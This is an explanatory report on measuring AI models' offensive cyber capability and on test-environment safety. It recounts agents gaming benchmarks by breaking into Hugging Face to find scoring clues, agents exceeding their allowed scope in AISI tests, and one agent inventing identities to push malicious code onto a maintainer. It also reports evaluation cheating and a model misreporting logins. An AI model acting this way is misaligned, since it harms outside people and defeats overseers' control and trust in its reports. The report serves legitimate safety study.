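Self-assessment is a bigger problem when a company judges its safeguards than when it rates a model's abilities, because it can earn money from a finished model only if it concludes that the safeguards are sufficient. Security is also a valuable market. Shao cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly twice the previous year's total.

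OpenAI's delays in August show that it will make some sacrifices, but not whether it would keep a finished model off the market for a year if the safeguards were inadequate, since it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient within four weeks of the first warning.

### Open-weight models

All these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can monitor conversations, block answers and close accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't see what those users do and can't recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

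Governments can still test open-weight models. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in December AISI compared its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. These assessments can warn defenders what to expect. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot respond to a worrying result with restrictions like those OpenAI placed on Astra.

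Open-weight models also limit how long gating can be effective. AISI estimates that the best of them are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, the period would be January to April 2027.

These dates are rough. AISI's study of the gap came out in July, before Astra, and a sudden advance by closed models could widen the gap. An open-weight model that matches an older model on a set of tests may also be worse at other things an attacker needs, as GLM-5.2's failure on Irregular's scenarios showed.

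Even so, the estimate shows roughly how quickly defenders have to act. Suppose a vetted researcher finds a serious flaw on the day a restricted model becomes available, and the software's maintainers repair it a month later. A company that installs the repair within a few weeks benefits fully from the head start. One that takes eight months could still be vulnerable when attackers get an open-weight model capable of finding the same flaw.

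## What do the tests say about attacks on real networks?

A model's score on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, doesn't directly show whether the model could take over a real network, such as that of a company that takes months to install patches. Ranges differ from working organisations in several ways, some of which make attacks easier and others harder.

### Where ranges are too easy, and where they are too hard

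| What a live organisation has | A range without it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Too easy | A security team can disconnect machines and close the attacker's route during the attack |
| A cost to being noticed | Too easy | On a range, a failed attempt usually costs the agent only time and tokens |
| Clutter, such as old files and forgotten machines | Too easy or too hard | Clutter wastes the agent's time, but it also contains mistakes the agent can use |
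| Scale | Too easy or too hard | A large network takes longer to search and has more weak points |
| Staff and suppliers | Mostly too hard | Attackers can deceive people or get in through another company, though alert staff may also stop them |

An agent that fails 10 times before reaching its goal and one that fails 50 times would both get full marks on a range without defenders. On a real network, the difference could matter. Suppose each failed attempt has a 2% chance of alerting a security team, which then ends the attack. The first agent would stay unnoticed about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the second about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

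The effect of clutter is harder to judge, because it can either confuse an agent or help it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when one of AISI's agents reached the live internet in July 2026, it mistook two unconnected software developers for targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses. A tidy range would not have confused it in this way. But real networks also accumulate mistakes that help attackers. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that AI can find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A range that experts have recently built and reviewed probably has fewer such mistakes.

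A range test measures whether an agent can break into one particular network, but a criminal group can try thousands and concentrate on the weak ones it finds.

A score on a cyber range therefore probably overstates what an agent could do to a bank that watches its network around the clock, but it may understate what the agent could do to a small firm with an unpatched server and nobody responsible for security.

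### FrontierCyber: real products under test conditions

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to test models on real products. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that does this with phones, routers, databases and online services. Irregular had found a serious drawback in each of the usual alternatives. Benchmarks built on published flaws are easy to repeat, but a model may remember the solution. Searching live software for new flaws avoids that problem, but the results depend on timing, luck and the choice of software. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker because the affected code never runs when people use the product.

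FrontierCyber keeps the real product and fixes the other conditions. Each challenge has three parts:

- **The environment** is the product itself, with its normal defences where the test equipment supports them.
- **The objective** is a specific result, such as reading a phone's messages or running commands on a server. A hidden string proves that the model achieved it.
- **The configuration** sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

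Some challenges use older versions of products with published flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they test exploitation more than discovery.

Irregular plans no route to the objective, so nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the code and how thoroughly other researchers have examined it, then checks the estimates against what models achieve. It also places markers in the environment to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are on the phone, so if a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

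Scores can go out of date quickly because real products change. A flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular considers two models comparable only if it tests them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if Irregular followed that rule.

In the first evaluations, models found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems. On one phone, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information. Irregular is reporting its findings through responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish details.

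These results carry over to real systems more directly than a range score does. If a model finds a flaw in the current version of a common database, that flaw exists wherever people run the same version in the same way. But to attack an organisation, an agent may also have to avoid detection and move between many machines, and Irregular still lists both as possible additions to its tests. The tests on phones in a rack also don't include an owner who might notice that something is wrong.

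### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of repaired flaws, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model known for its persistence. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

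These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

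OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked to Hugging Face for clues about how the benchmark was scored, so that they could cheat their way to a pass. On 10 July, one agent found a working login that someone had left exposed online. By the following afternoon, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they then began moving deeper into its systems.

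The incident is strong evidence that agents can combine their skills outside a simulation. The agents found weaknesses, wrote code, used tools and pursued a goal for days on a live network where nobody had prepared a route. They also divided the work, which a test of a single agent cannot measure. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Wijk and colleagues think the group's research on the scoring system achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

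GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, yet agents running Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company may have been an easier target, at least once the agents had a login. Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries may also succeed where one gets stuck, or the unreleased model may have done the hardest work. The incident therefore doesn't show that Sol could have broken into the company alone. It also doesn't clearly contradict OpenAI's decision to rate Sol below Critical, since Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target.

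The agents got deep into the company's network but found little that helped them fool the scoring system. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended and the attack was slowing. We can't tell from a single incident how often such an attack would succeed. Few criminals could run several hundred agents on unreleased models, although the cost of doing something similar will probably fall.

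A smaller accident gives clearer evidence that the skills needed to solve a test puzzle can be enough to break into a weak real target. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The model apparently thought the site was part of the simulation. It exploited a basic weakness, then found and used a login for the site.

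### Reports from the field

The Hugging Face attack came from a developer's own test. Most evidence about criminals and spies comes from companies and government agencies that have detected them.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its AI model, Claude, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders could not easily check its account.

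Three months later, in February, the International AI Safety Report judged that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported" (quoted in TechInformed). This fits Anthropic's account, in which people still directed the campaign at its most important points. It is much harder to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, which agents planned and carried out themselves. The judgement may still be true of malicious groups' use of AI, since no attacker directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

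In early November, Martin reported that technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, so their attacks could increase without much use of the newly discovered flaws.

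Many of these attackers used agent software designed for authorised security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Martin reports that one such tool was apparently behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network. The NCSC cautions that future versions may be stealthier, but believes good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

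Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity by people or agents. A count of incidents so far may therefore miss damage that has yet to happen.

### Why capability and harm can diverge

About a week after the NCSC described the attacks as unoriginal, it published a post with a much more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two positions are consistent because the strongest models can do much more than most attackers currently do with AI.

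Part of the reason is that developers restrict what their best models will do for the public, and open-weight models are some months behind. Attackers also have little reason to use an advanced ability when a simpler method works. A criminal who can get into a company through a flaw it should have fixed last year doesn't need a zero-day. Old methods could remain common for years, even among attackers with excellent models.

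Observed harm is also incomplete evidence, because defenders mostly learn about attacks by detecting them. The NCSC's description of AI-assisted attacks as noisy can only apply to the ones it knows about. Its figures might not include a skilled group quietly using a better model.

Harm can also rise without any improvement in the best models. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 1% of the time. A budget of $10,000 pays for 100 attempts and produces one break-in on average. If the cost falls to $10, the same budget produces ten break-ins on average, although the agent is no more skilled. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly describes AI as unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

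The shortage of novel AI attacks on real networks is weak evidence against a Critical rating, because OpenAI's definition concerns what a model can do, and attackers may not have used that ability yet. A perfect score on a cyber range is a poor predictor of next year's losses, which also depend on who can use the model and how quickly organisations fix their systems.

### What happened when AISI made its tests more realistic

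Testers could learn more about real attacks by making their tests more realistic, but this can put people outside the test at risk. AISI discovered this in late July 2026 while running seven models on two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

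AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said several had come close to succeeding.

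AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they had not escaped from the test environment. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents sometimes went beyond their limits even when they had everything they needed.

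It is unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, Mythos 5 concluded that the website it was using was probably genuine, but it seems to have decided that the developers were still part of the exercise. This makes it harder to learn about real attacks from the incident, because an agent that believes it is in an exercise may take risks it would avoid elsewhere or attempt things it would otherwise refuse.

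AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered them quickly enough as models improved.

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reached real systems during testing. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there could be victims nobody knew about.

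### What a sealed test leaves out

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them. When AISI ran Zero Energy in November, the agents had no internet access.

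Sealing a test range off from the internet protects outsiders, but it also removes part of an attacker's work. The agent can't look up a product's documentation, download a missing tool, read about a flaw published that morning, or research a company's staff and suppliers. In Google DeepMind's survey of severe attacks, reconnaissance was often a bottleneck, and much of that work would normally involve the internet.

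A sealed test also prevents the agent from finding a published solution online and keeps conditions the same across runs. This matters because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Some testers want to keep a controlled internet connection. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that measuring a model properly requires getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular has had its own accident with internet access, and says it is working with others on new standards. Lahav is right that a sealed test can miss important abilities, but a connected agent might attack systems whose owners have not agreed to the test.

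A stored copy of the web could recover some of the lost realism. OpenAI now uses one when it trains its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). In a cyber test, an agent could use such a copy to read documentation and research a target, but it couldn't send anything to a real person or attack a real server. Simulated employees, like those in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, could replace some of the human contact, though neither they nor the copy would be as unpredictable as the real internet.

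Testers who do allow a connection need controls that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limiting the agent's permissions, using login details that expire quickly and practising emergency shutdowns.

This caution is still needed with newer models. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other people's systems depend on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's own tests had been more reassuring, as Astra never attacked the systems around an impossible hacking task. The model's behaviour may depend heavily on the situation, so good results in one test don't justify giving it an open connection in another.

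Cutting a test range off from the internet makes a model's failure harder to interpret than its success. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run without the internet, so access could hardly have changed the conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and it's unclear from those runs whether it would also have failed with the documentation and tools available to a real attacker. A developer that wants to rate a model below a threshold because it failed on an offline range therefore needs other evidence that the lack of internet access didn't cause the failure.
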